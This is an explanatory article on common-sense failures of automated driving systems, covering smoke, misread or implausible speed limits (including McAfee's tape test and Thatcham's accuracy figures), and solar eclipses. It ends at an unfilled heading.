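# Common-sense failures of self-driving cars: implausible speed limits, eclipses and smoke

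## What is a common-sense failure in a self-driving car?

A self-driving car uses sensors and a computer to detect what is around it and to steer, brake and accelerate. Hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within set conditions and without human supervision, is called an automated driving system (ADS). Robotaxi companies run these systems in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Cars run by Waymo, the largest of these companies, had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study cited in Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). Even a car with a good crash record can have a common-sense failure, which is an error in a situation that an ordinary driver would understand correctly from general knowledge of the world, without special training.

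The evidence for such failures is uneven. It is strong for smoke, though it comes from a single event. In June 2026 a driverless car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, entered a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, and Zoox then recalled the software on 105 vehicles. The company's own account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The evidence is weaker for implausible speed limits, such as a motorway number on a residential street, because the documented misreadings come mainly from cars that a human supervises. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a failure to a solar eclipse, and that worry rests on reasoning about how the systems work.

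### From sensor to steering wheel

Most robotaxis carry three kinds of sensor. Cameras passively record incoming light in colour and fine detail, but software has to estimate distance from the picture. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections to build a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings, by day or night. Radar does much the same with radio waves, but in less detail. Rain and fog degrade cameras and lidar but hardly affect radar, as Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a history of the field's sensors. Waymo (2024) gave its sixth-generation system 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it was about to begin driverless operation with this system. Tesla relies mainly on eight cameras. Many systems also use a detailed map of lanes, signals and often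 speed limits, which engineers prepare in advance.

Extra sensors help with only some of these problems. Darkness at noon leaves cameras with less light but doesn't affect lidar or radar. The number on a speed limit sign is painted, so the car has to get it from a camera or the map, and even four lidars add almost nothing.

Software then turns the sensor data into motion. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the traditional design into four steps. Perception identifies the objects around the car and where they are. Prediction estimates where the moving ones will be a few seconds later. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a ball rolls into the road. Perception detects a small round object, prediction extends its track to the far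 kerb, and planning may select a path behind it without slowing the car. A person would brake because a child may be running after the ball. The sensors have not detected a child, so the car would have to infer the danger from knowledge about balls and children. Yu and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in automated driving is moving from perception to this sort of reasoning, though they grant that nobody has fully solved perception.

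The alternative is to train one neural network to do the whole job, from sensor input to driving path. This is called end-to-end learning, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies that have adopted it. In either design, the software that turns what the car senses into what it does is called the driving policy.

The choice between a modular design and an end-to-end network matters most after something has gone wrong. If a modular car speeds up at an absurd sign, an engineer can check whether perception misread the digits or planning accepted a number it should have rejected. A pure end-to-end network has no separate perception and planning stages to check. Miller imagines one that brakes, and nobody can tell whether it did so for a red light, a pedestrian or a missing manhole cover. However, modular systems lose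 information each time one module passes its output to the next, and hand-written rules fail in scenes their writers did not foresee.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two camps are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one large model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part, a sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects and their meaning. The slow part is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together. It draws on the general knowledge in Google's Gemini. A slide by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also shows a "world decoder" that produces predictions and driving actions. Any common sense in such a car probably comes through the slow part, but Yu and colleagues regard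 the mismatch between slow deliberation and millisecond control as unresolved. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at its scale, but Waymo competes with companies that use such systems, so his statement alone is not enough to establish this.

### With and without a supervisor

The version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to car owners is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and sets the speed, but a human must supervise it and remains responsible. Waymo and Zoox run driverless cars, and Tesla now does too. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that Tesla's driverless fleet is growing, though its robotaxis in California still have safety drivers.

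A supervised car's safety record does not directly show how safe an unsupervised car would be, because it reflects both the driver and the machine. Miller notes that Tesla reported about 2.9 million miles between major collisions for its supervised system, against roughly 505,000 for the average American driver. The Tesla figure leaves out every mistake that a driver caught in time. By Miller's count, Tesla's robotaxis had three crashes in about 7,000 miles during the first month of their Austin pilot. Three crashes are too few to establish a rate, and the two Tesla figures count different kinds of crash, but the supervised figure is still not a reliable forecast of how often the robotaxis will crash.

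A misread sign in a supervised car shows that a camera and its software can get a sign wrong, but not whether a robotaxi with a map and a different planner would act on the misreading.

A driverless car needs other safeguards in place of a human supervisor. The operator first limits the car to its operational design domain (ODD), the range of roads, weather, light and speeds for which engineers designed the system. When the car cannot safely continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Miller mentions a Waymo that met dense fog in San Francisco, pulled over in a safe place and suspended the trip. The car can also call on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers its questions or suggests a path while the car still does the driving.

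Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks these remote assistants matter more than the companies admit. He argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that they in effect supply the common sense the software lacks. This works only if the car recognizes when it needs help, and the assistant then understands the scene, has the time and authority to resolve it, and gets the answer right. A common-sense failure tends to prevent the first step, because a car whose software is confident in a wrong interpretation of the scene does not request help.

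Robotaxis also differ from human drivers in that a whole fleet may run the same software. In a correlated failure, several cars fail together because of a shared cause, such as a model, a map or a support centre. A fix can reach just as many cars. In a software recall, the manufacturer formally notifies the regulator of a safety defect and fixes it with new software.

### Three ways for a scene to be new

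Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike a model's training data in appearance, in meaning or in how familiar parts are combined. Koopman gives the example of a system trained only on dry and wet roads. The system may arbitrarily treat a damp road, which falls between the two, as either dry or wet, and it has no basis for responding to a frozen road, which is very different from both.

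Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) formally define a "corner case", a near-synonym of edge case, in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. Let $x$ be what the sensor records, $y$ the correct label for it, and $P_D$ the distribution of the training data. A new sample is a corner case when $P_D(x,y) \approx 0$. In the covariate type, the picture as a whole looks unlike the training data but contains familiar kinds of things, so $P_D(x) \approx 0$ but $P_D(y) > 0$. In the semantic type, the picture looks ordinary overall but contains something new, so $P_D(y) \approx 0$.

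Smoke degrades the input and fits the covariate definition well, because it changes much of the image while the street behind it still holds the usual cars, kerbs and people. Schmidt and colleagues add that a condition stops being a corner case once a model has been trained on it, so smoke is a corner case only for a model trained on little of it.

The definitions do not cover an absurd speed limit, because the input is familiar and only its meaning is impossible. The plate and digits look normal, and signs with that number are common in the training data, so a detector for strange-looking images would not flag the sign. The number is wrong for the street, but a module that reads signs the same way everywhere cannot take the street into account. Schmidt and colleagues similarly observe that known objects in odd places are not corner cases for a model that ignores location.

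Night-like darkness at noon is a new combination of familiar conditions. Training data can include many dark streets and many midday streets, so a single dark frame looks like any other evening. It is odd only because of the time of day or because the sun was shining brightly ten minutes earlier. An older scheme, *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021), groups time of day with weather as a shift in the whole domain. That works for a model with no night driving in its training data, but it doesn't cover darkness at noon when the model has trained on both day and night.

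Koopman's more everyday example of a new combination is a stop sign on a pole with somebody's hand on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct behaviour depends on how the three relate.

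Outsiders can say little about how often each kind of unusual situation causes a commercial car to fail. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026), a research system averaged about 65 percent planning accuracy across six sets of unusual scenes. It did worst where it had to reason about traffic signs and second worst in low visibility. The sign errors occurred because the system underrated the relevance of signs, which were often small or off to one side, and not because it believed an impossible number. The ranking comes from a laboratory system, so it is at most suggestive for commercial cars.

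Human drivers meet unfamiliar scenes too. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education can reason through situations they have never seen before. Koopman emphasizes something more modest, the feeling that a scene is off. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed without quite knowing why. Slowing gave him time to notice that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see.

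### The dispute over "edge case"

In the industry, an "edge case" is a rare situation at the limit of what engineers built a system to handle. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, found no unified definition; some writers reserve "edge case" for one parameter at its boundary and "corner case" for an awkward combination of normal ones. The survey defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention. Jeremy Carlson of S&P Global Mobility similarly described edge cases to Tech Brew as odd examples that are unlikely in regular driving but that the system must still manage safely. Koopman objects to a looser use of the term by company publicists to dismiss an embarrassing video.

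On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless systems about a pattern of failures over several months (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to detect and respond to them a "functional insufficiency". He does not define that term, but in safety engineering it means that a system works as designed and the design is not good enough for the situation. He summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month and reminded them of his enforcement powers. The letter establishes that there is a pattern, but it gives no counts from which to judge how large it is.

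Koopman makes a similar demand from nearly the opposite premise. He defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents, however common it is in the world, such as a heavy parka in summer, or a high-visibility vest for a car whose training avoided construction zones. By that definition, an emergency scene is an edge case for any car that mishandles it for lack of training, and calling it one doesn't excuse the failure. Rare events can be severe, and there are so many different ones that their combined risk is large even though each is unlikely. He compares the training data to a million lottery tickets, which reveal a lot about small prizes but almost certainly include no jackpot. A large fleet also encounters rare events repeatedly. Waymo had covered 270 million driverless miles by July 2026, according to Understanding Robots, so an event that happens once in a million miles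 would have happened about 270 times.

Koopman counts any mistake without an equipment defect as an edge case. That makes the term too broad to help an investigator explain a mistake. For example, a planner with a badly written rule would count as under-trained. Morrison uses the term only for events that are rare in the world, which anyone can check against a city's log of fire calls. Morrison's meaning seems more useful to a regulator, while Koopman's may be more useful to an engineer deciding what data to collect next.

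The term used for a failure affects what the company has to do about it. If a smoke-filled street counts as an edge case in the excusing sense, the company logs it, adds some training data and carries on. Classing it as a functional insufficiency means the design is at fault, and the company has to show the regulator a repair.

It also affects what goes into a safety test, since somebody has to argue for including a rare event but not an ordinary one. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces work on national competency standards for automated vehicles. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the agency hopes to finish them before the current presidential term ends. Streetsblog USA says those standards should cover exceptional situations, such as an officer's hand signal that contradicts the traffic light, and should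 make companies demonstrate what the car does when its confidence drops.

Morrison's list explicitly includes smoke. An eclipse is rare at any one place, but astronomers can predict it to the minute years ahead, so an operator has ample time to decide what its cars should do that day.

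## What does a car do with a speed limit that makes no sense?

Unlike an eclipse, an absurd speed limit comes without notice. A car can encounter one on any street because its camera misreads a digit, its map is out of date, or somebody has put up a joke sign. The car's response depends on how its software handles each step: finding the sign, reading it, deciding whether it applies to this lane and this kind of vehicle, comparing it with the map, and choosing a speed. A later step can correct an earlier mistake only if engineers have designed it to.

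### From the sign to the set speed

A neural network searches each camera frame for anything that looks like a road sign. This works well in good conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Each car recognized every unaltered sign of the types it supported in all three runs. But the test was easy, because the team drove at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons and used only stop signs and 25 mph signs.

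A network can also detect a sign that doesn't apply to the road. In April 2021 a Tesla owner named Andy Weedman noticed that his Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. The car was reacting to a large stop sign printed on a billboard. Futurism, a technology news site, describes his follow-up video, in which the car slows from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, switched on. The network correctly detected a picture of a stop sign, but it had no way to use the fact that advertisements don't regulate traffic. Tesla could train its cars to ignore signs on billboards, but Futurism cites an objection from the motoring site Jalopnik that such a car might also ignore real signs. The video shows that this kind of error happens, but it is one owner's recording of software that is now more than five years old,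 so it is weak evidence of how often current cars make the mistake.

Next the software reads the number. A 3 and an 8 differ by a few strokes, and dirt, glare or a bent plate can hide the difference. The camera sees the sign many times as the car approaches, which helps, but the result also depends on what the software stores. Wang's team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Storing signs is sensible, since a lorry may block the view at the last moment, but it can also preserve a mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker has to fool the car only once to make it detect a false sign, but throughout the approach to make it miss a real one. An accidental misreading may persist in the same way, unless a clearer later view replaces it.

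A car can read the number on a speed limit sign correctly and still be wrong to obey it. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* gives the example of a 50 mph sign between a freeway and its exit lane. Human drivers can tell from the layout that the limit is for the exit. A car that is staying on the freeway but applies the limit to itself brakes in fast traffic. A limit for trucks creates the same problem when the camera detects the number but misses the word above it. So does a minimum speed, which on American freeways often appears just below the maximum in similar black figures.

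The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a driver-assistance feature that shows the current limit and either warns a speeding driver or restrains the car. It defines an "applicable" sign as one that is meant for the vehicle's category and covers at least one lane of its carriageway, so an applicable sign may not bind the lane the car is in. The regulation also covers signs that show no number, or a number with a stroke through it, which marks the end of a limit. For these, the car has to know the default limit for that type of road. If the camera detects the number but misses the stroke, the car reads the sign as the start of that limit.

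The regulation lets manufacturers determine the limit from signs, electronic map data or both. Dirt and billboards don't affect map data, but it goes out of date. TRL's *Enjoy driving with ISA*, a defence of the technology from a British transport research organisation, concedes that map data can take a while to update when a limit changes. It attributes this mostly to policy, because authorities do not yet reliably send new limits to cars in digital form. Fraunhofer describes a stricter arrangement for driverless fleets that stay within a mapped area. The operator records the signs on the map in advance and agrees changes, including temporary roadworks, with the city or county. This solves the problems of the exit-lane sign and the billboard, but the car may still have the wrong limit if a contractor puts out a sign and nobody tells the operator.

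Finally, the car chooses a speed. The limit is normally the maximum, and the planner slows the car for a bend or a queue. In Wang's tests, the cars that read speed signs displayed a new limit only once they were halfway past the sign, which is where the limit begins. Many cars only display the limit on the dashboard, where a wrong one is merely annoying, but it becomes dangerous when the car passes it to the cruise control.

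### A 35 read as 85

The best-known demonstration of a car speeding up because it misread a speed limit is in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). McAfee, a computer-security company, tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both used a camera system with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance equipment. The researchers put a short piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera read it as 85. The driver's display showed 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate towards that speed. The driver braked well before the car reached it.

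The car accelerated only when the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, which made the car adopt whatever limit the sign reader had found. Beene (2020) points out in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that the hardware was also old, because Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016.

According to Beene, Mobileye replied that the tape could fool a human driver too. It added that it had designed the system to assist a driver, and that autonomous cars would check their cameras against other sources such as crowd-sourced maps. A person might well misread the plate at a glance, but very few people would then try to do 85 past a row of houses, so the comparison with human drivers covers only the misreading. The argument about maps is better, because a map can supply some of what a person knows about the street.

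Much of the technology has changed since. McAfee could not fool a 2020 vehicle with the then-latest Mobileye camera, but described its testing as very limited. It also noted that the newest Teslas at the time did not seem to read speed signs at all. Tesla's Full Self-Driving now finds the speed limit from cameras and map data, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026).

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether this general kind of tampering works on newer cars. They reproduced three published methods of altering signs and tried them in 30 combinations of method, sign and car. Only two combinations worked, both on stop signs and on the same car. None of the 18 involving speed limit signs worked. In the original papers, attacks carried from one model to another had an average success rate of 51.6 percent, so production cars look much harder to fool than laboratory models.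 The result is reassuring about tampering in general, but it does not retest McAfee's attack. The methods Wang and colleagues tried were meant to keep a car from detecting a sign, whereas McAfee's tape made the car read 35 as 85.

### How often do ordinary cars show the wrong limit?

Cars misread speed limits even when nobody has tampered with the signs, and the EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance (ISA) have made these errors easier to count. ISA has been compulsory on new cars in the EU since July 2024. To be approved, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90 percent of a 250-mile test and display each new limit within two seconds of the car passing the sign, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

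Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, thought this was the wrong measure. Its staff drove three cars a little over 4,500 miles on British roads over more than three weeks, and also recorded whether each car had the right number every time the limit changed. Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for each car.

| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, by change of limit |
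|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The two columns differ because a wrong number often lasts for only a short stretch. Suppose a car drives 100 miles, passes 20 changes of limit and gets five of them wrong, each time showing the wrong number for a mile until the next sign or the map corrects it. The car is correct for 95 percent of the distance but at only 75 percent of the changes. The second figure matters more for safety, because the driver or the cruise control is about to adjust the car's speed when the limit changes.

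All three cars also displayed numbers that are not legal speed limits in the United Kingdom, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports Thatcham's warning that such a reading can cause harsh braking or acceleration when a car links ISA to its adaptive cruise control. The warning describes a risk and does not report a crash. A reading of 5 or 10 may not have been a misread digit, since British car parks and private estates put up signs with those numbers. In that case, the camera read the sign correctly, but the car failed to recognise that it did not apply to the public road.

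The number of errors doesn't show how large each one is. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually off by about 10 mph, while the BMW, which was wrong least often, tended to be off by much more. He also said that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs. Both conditions are ordinary, but approval tests are easier because the European Commission requires a system to recognize signs that are of standard design, correctly placed and free of significant damage such as fading or vandalism.

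Al-Ani's remedy is a filter that rejects any reading not on the market's list of recognized limits. This is simple and would have removed every 100 mph reading in the British test. But it would not catch a 70 mph reading on a residential street, because 70 is a valid limit on British motorways. A national list would not have helped McAfee's Tesla either, because one toll road in Texas has an 85 mph limit. A useful filter has to account for the particular road as well as the country.

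Testing standards are moving towards Thatcham's measure. A draft protocol from Euro NCAP (2024), which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, awards points for more than 80 percent accuracy by distance and further points for more than 80 percent by event. On Thatcham's figures, the Tesla would earn both sets of points and the MG only the first. Al-Ani wants a minimum of 90 percent by event, which the BMW would barely reach.

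Thatcham did not test a robotaxi. A robotaxi operator that maintains its own map of one city should get limits right more often than a mass-market car that has to work across a continent, but its cars have no driver to ignore a wrong one. The European Commission requires intelligent speed assistance (ISA) systems to display a question mark beside any limit they have assumed for lack of a reliable one. A driverless car's software needs some equivalent way to flag a doubtful limit to the planner.

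### Should the car believe an 85?

Software could weigh a sign against other information about the street, as in this calculation with invented numbers. A car is on a street that its map lists as 35 mph, and the camera reports 85. Assume the real limit is either 35 or 85. Before the camera reads anything, the chance that a street like this has a limit of 85 is 1 in 100,000. The camera reads a true 35 as 85 once in 1,000 times, and it reads a true 85 correctly 99 percent of the time.

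Now imagine 10 million such readings. About 100 come from streets where the limit really is 85, and the camera gets 99 of them right. Nearly all the rest come from 35 mph streets, and the camera misreads about 10,000 of those as 85. So out of roughly 10,100 reports of 85, only 99 are true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{limit is } 85 \mid \text{camera reads } 85) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0098$$

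The chance that the limit is 85 is about 1 percent, even though the camera reads 35 mph signs correctly 99.9 percent of the time. A module that reports only its confidence in the digits leaves out how rare such a limit is on such a street, which is the most important part of the calculation. On a type of road where one in 1,000 limits was 85, the same reading would have about an even chance of being correct.

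The car could read the sign again. If a second reading were independent of the first and also came out as 85, the probability that 85 is correct would rise from 1 percent to about 91 percent. But successive frames of the same sign are not independent. Tape, mud or a bent plate affects all of them, and a network that misreads the sign from 50 metres may also misread it from 40. Software that counted every frame as independent evidence would assign near certainty to a wrong number within a fraction of a second. A different sign further down the road is much better evidence.

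A prank sign is a harder problem because the camera reads it correctly. If someone bolts a fake 85 sign to a post, the camera reports 85, and better digit recognition won't help. The software has to estimate how often signs on that kind of street display a number that no authority has approved. The map is still useful here because the prankster hasn't changed it.

Trusting the map can also be dangerous. Suppose the map lists 55 mph and the camera reads 35 from a temporary sign at roadworks. If the engineers have again set the chance of any departure from the map at 1 in 100,000, the car again concludes that the camera has almost certainly misread the sign, and it passes the road workers at 55. But temporary limits are far more common than 1 in 100,000. If 1 in 200 stretches mapped at 55 has a temporary limit of 35 at any given time, and the camera is as accurate as before, the chance that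 the sign is genuine rises to about 83 percent.

A single setting for how far to trust the map therefore cannot work. The car should require strong evidence before accepting a speed limit of 85 on a residential street, but little before accepting one of 35 where it also detects cones, barriers and people in high-visibility vests. Human drivers make this adjustment without calculating. Engineers can write rules for some of these cases, and a model that reasons in language about the whole scene might handle more.

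### Why the lower number isn't always safer

One seemingly easy solution is to obey the lower limit. On a city street this is often right, because driving at 35 where 55 is allowed loses a little time, while the opposite mistake could kill somebody. The decision therefore depends on the harm from each mistake as well as the probability of each limit.

The rule fails when the lower number is absurd. Suppose a car on a freeway reads a 5 mph sign, as Thatcham's cars did on British roads, and brakes to obey it. A driver 300 feet behind at 65 mph would then be closing at 60 mph, or 88 feet per second, and would have about three and a half seconds to recognize that the car ahead has almost stopped for no visible reason and brake or change lanes. Weedman's billboard created the same danger at a lower speed, and so does the 50 mph sign at Fraunhofer's exit lane.

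It seems better for the car to compare what would happen under each possible limit. If it is traveling at 65 mph on a clear freeway and reads a limit of 5 where its map lists 65, the reasonable response is to stay with the traffic, perhaps slow a little, and look for other evidence such as a queue, flashing lights or a second sign. If it reads a limit of 35 on a 55 mph road lined with cones, it should slow down smoothly. The car can ask for remote assistance at low speed, but on a freeway it covers almost 1,000 feet in ten seconds, so it may have passed the sign, and the reason for it, before anybody answers.

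### Speeding on purpose

A car can also exceed a speed limit it has read correctly. In the United States, the supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving has driving modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, and it can exceed the posted limit. In Europe, Claims Journal reports, Tesla instead offers "Speed Offset", which lets the driver choose a margin above the limit, and "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic.

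Electrek's *Watch Tesla driver plea with police after FSD drove 64 mph* explains that version 14 of the software replaced an adjustable offset with the named modes, so owners could no longer cap how far the car exceeded the limit. Many have asked for a hard cap. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has refused, calling a user-set limit an "anti-pattern" and saying the company would rather make the software smarter.

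Driving slightly above the limit to keep up with traffic is probably not a common-sense failure, since plenty of people do it. But it can be hard to distinguish from misreading the limit. The driver in Electrek's headline was going about 64 mph in a 45 mph zone in Parker, Colorado. The article's writer had also got a ticket, when his car, in Standard mode, accelerated to 78 km/h on a 50 km/h road. He blames the design, and he may well be right. But the car in Parker could also have reached that speed if it had wrongly taken the limit to be 65 mph. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know which limit the software was using at that moment.

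A pedestrians' association in Brussels found Teslas speeding on 55 percent of the 30 km/h stretches it tested, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. It is again unclear whether misread signs or the cars' settings caused the speeding. Tesla needs better cameras or maps if the cars misread the signs, but if the settings were the cause, the company could stop the speeding by changing them, and a regulator could require it to.

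Some European authorities have tried to stop Tesla's system from exceeding speed limits. In April 2026 the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that EU states vote against approving the system unless Tesla removed that ability. In July the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, objected that a Tesla could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if the surrounding traffic was going faster than the limit. France has since allowed road trials, in September, and EVWire, an electric-vehicle newsletter, describes the Swedish government as now in favour, subject to the safety case.

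Officials in Estonia and Denmark say the driver is responsible for keeping to the limit. That fairly describes the law on supervised cars, but it doesn't cover driverless cars, whose speed the company alone decides. The EU committee has postponed its discussion of the supervised system from 1 December 2026 to 15 December, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. A rejection would also cancel the approvals that individual countries have already given.

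## Can an eclipse or a glaring sun mislead a self-driving car?

Nobody has publicly reported an eclipse failure, but this is little reassurance because hardly anybody has published a test. The only public test seems to be from August 2017, when Torc Robotics, an American developer of self-driving vehicles, ran its car around Blacksburg, Virginia, while the moon covered 91 percent of the sun. Torc said the car successfully handled highways and city streets, but did not say how many miles it drove or whether a human ever took over. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that the car can handle even a partial eclipse.

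Two total eclipses have since crossed regions with self-driving projects. The first passed over Texas in the early afternoon of 8 April 2024. Austin lay in the path of totality, the strip of ground from which the moon hides the whole sun. A month earlier, Axios' *Waymo's Austin vehicles eschew humans behind wheel* (2024) had reported that Waymo's cars there were running with nobody at the wheel. The second eclipse crossed Iceland and northern Spain on 12 August 2026. There were probably few driverless cars in its path, since in June Digital Journal's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) still described Europe's trials as due to start over the coming months. No operator appears to have published an account of what its vehicles did on either day. They may have driven normally, or the companies may have parked them for the afternoon.

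### How much light does an eclipse take away?

Photographers count changes in light in halvings, which they call stops. If a fraction $f$ of the light remains, the number of halvings is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

In Torc's test the moon left 9 percent of the sun uncovered, so $n = \log_2(1/0.09) \approx 3.5$, assuming that the light falls in proportion to the covered area. This assumption is reasonable because *Measuring Zenith Sky Brightness and Color Changes* (Birriel, Schwegman and Hargesheimer, 2026) reports that in earlier eclipses the brightness of the sky overhead fell in that proportion until the moon covered 99.8 percent of the sun.

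Totality is far darker. The astronomer Rick Fienberg, in *How Dark Does It Get During a Total Solar Eclipse?*, gives typical light levels for an eclipse around noon on a sunny day. The table lists his figures, plus a row for Torc's test calculated as 9 percent of full sunlight.

| Condition | Light on the ground (lux) | Halvings below full sun |
|---|---|---|
| Full midday sun | 100,000 | 0 |
| 91% covered, as in Torc's test | about 9,000 | 3.5 |
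| 99% covered, like an overcast day | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| Totality | about 5 | about 14 |
| Night with a full moon | under 0.5 | more than 17 |

A photographer's light readings in *Change of sky brightness during Total Solar Eclipse (Aug 21, 2017)* show a slightly smaller drop of 13 halvings, to about 1/8,000 of normal midday light. Totality therefore cuts daylight by a factor of roughly ten thousand. Torc's car still had about nine times as much light as on Fienberg's overcast day, and totality would have halved that light about ten more times, so the test provides almost no evidence of how the car would have coped with totality.

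### What changes for the sensors

A camera can make up for lost light with a longer exposure, but only to a point. If it exposes each frame for 1/10,000 of a second in full sun, it would need about 0.8 seconds to collect the same amount of light after the brightness had halved 13 times. A car at 30 mph travels 36 feet in that time, which would blur the picture. So the camera has to amplify a weaker signal, which adds grain, and rely on headlights and street lamps.

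However, cars face the same problem every evening. NASA's *measuring dimming daylight* compares totality to twilight about 30 minutes after sunset, and a moonlit night is ten times darker, so totality should not be too dark for a robotaxi that already works at night. A car designed only for daylight would be outside its operational design domain during totality. In 2024 that could have lasted up to 4 minutes and 27 seconds, the longest totality in the United States according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Planning For and Lessons From the 2024 Total Solar Eclipse*.

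Lidar and radar don't depend on sunlight, and lidar may work slightly better during totality because its detector picks up less stray light. Torc's chief executive, Michael Fleming, said in 2017 that people and cameras both have trouble staring into the sun, and that radar and lidar make up for it.

The light also changes quickly. Fienberg puts the fall from 99 percent coverage to totality at barely a minute, which is too fast for human pupils to follow. The light drops 200-fold, halving about every eight seconds. If a car at 60 mph passes from full sun to 100 lux over the first 150 feet of a tunnel, the light halves ten times in 1.7 seconds, more than 40 times as fast as in the eclipse. A camera that takes 30 frames a second gets more than 200 frames to adjust to each halving in the eclipse, but only about five in the tunnel. A car that can drive into tunnels on sunny days is therefore very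 unlikely to fail because of how quickly an eclipse darkens.

### What is strange apart from the darkness

During totality, sunset colours appear all around the horizon, rather than on one side as at an ordinary dusk, because the land outside the moon's shadow is still in sunlight. The light overhead also changes colour. Birriel and her colleagues measured it through coloured filters in Kentucky and Ohio in 2024 and found that red faded more than blue. A model trained on millions of ordinary evenings has probably never processed an image quite like this. But the unusual part is mostly sky, and the lanes, kerbs and cars below look much as they do at dusk, so it's hard to see why the car would lose track of them.

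An eclipse also brings darkness at an unusual hour. Software that ignores the time of day will drive as it would at dusk, which is the right thing to do. Trouble is more likely if engineers used the clock, for example, to switch between day and night settings, because the car would then use its day settings in deep twilight. Operators don't publish such details, so outsiders cannot tell whether any car works this way.

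During an eclipse, people may be harder for a self-driving car to handle than the sky. Axios' *Texas driving tips during the 2024 total solar eclipse* (2024) reports that Texas officials worried many people would stare upward while driving or crossing a street. Drivers may also stop on the shoulder of a freeway and get out to watch. A prediction model learns from ordinary days, when somebody who steps off the kerb usually keeps walking. It may do badly with a person who stops halfway across to look up, or with a family standing beside their car on the shoulder, where normally nobody stands.

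How many people do this depends partly on the weather. The Texas Department of Public Safety prepared for as many as 1.1 million visitors (*DPS Urges Texans, Visitors to Follow Safety Guidelines*, 2024), but traffic flowed freely in the state's metropolitan areas and much of Texas had less congestion than usual, according to Hammons's *Traffic gets eclipsed in Texas* (2024). The Federal Highway Administration credits good planning and cloud along the path. In Spain, where the authorities expected up to 6 million visitors in 2026, the interior minister asked people to watch from 350 official observation points, according to Khaleej Times' *Solar eclipse 2026* (2026). A robotaxi operator could use a list of such places to keep its cars away from the crowds.

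### Did human drivers crash more during an eclipse?

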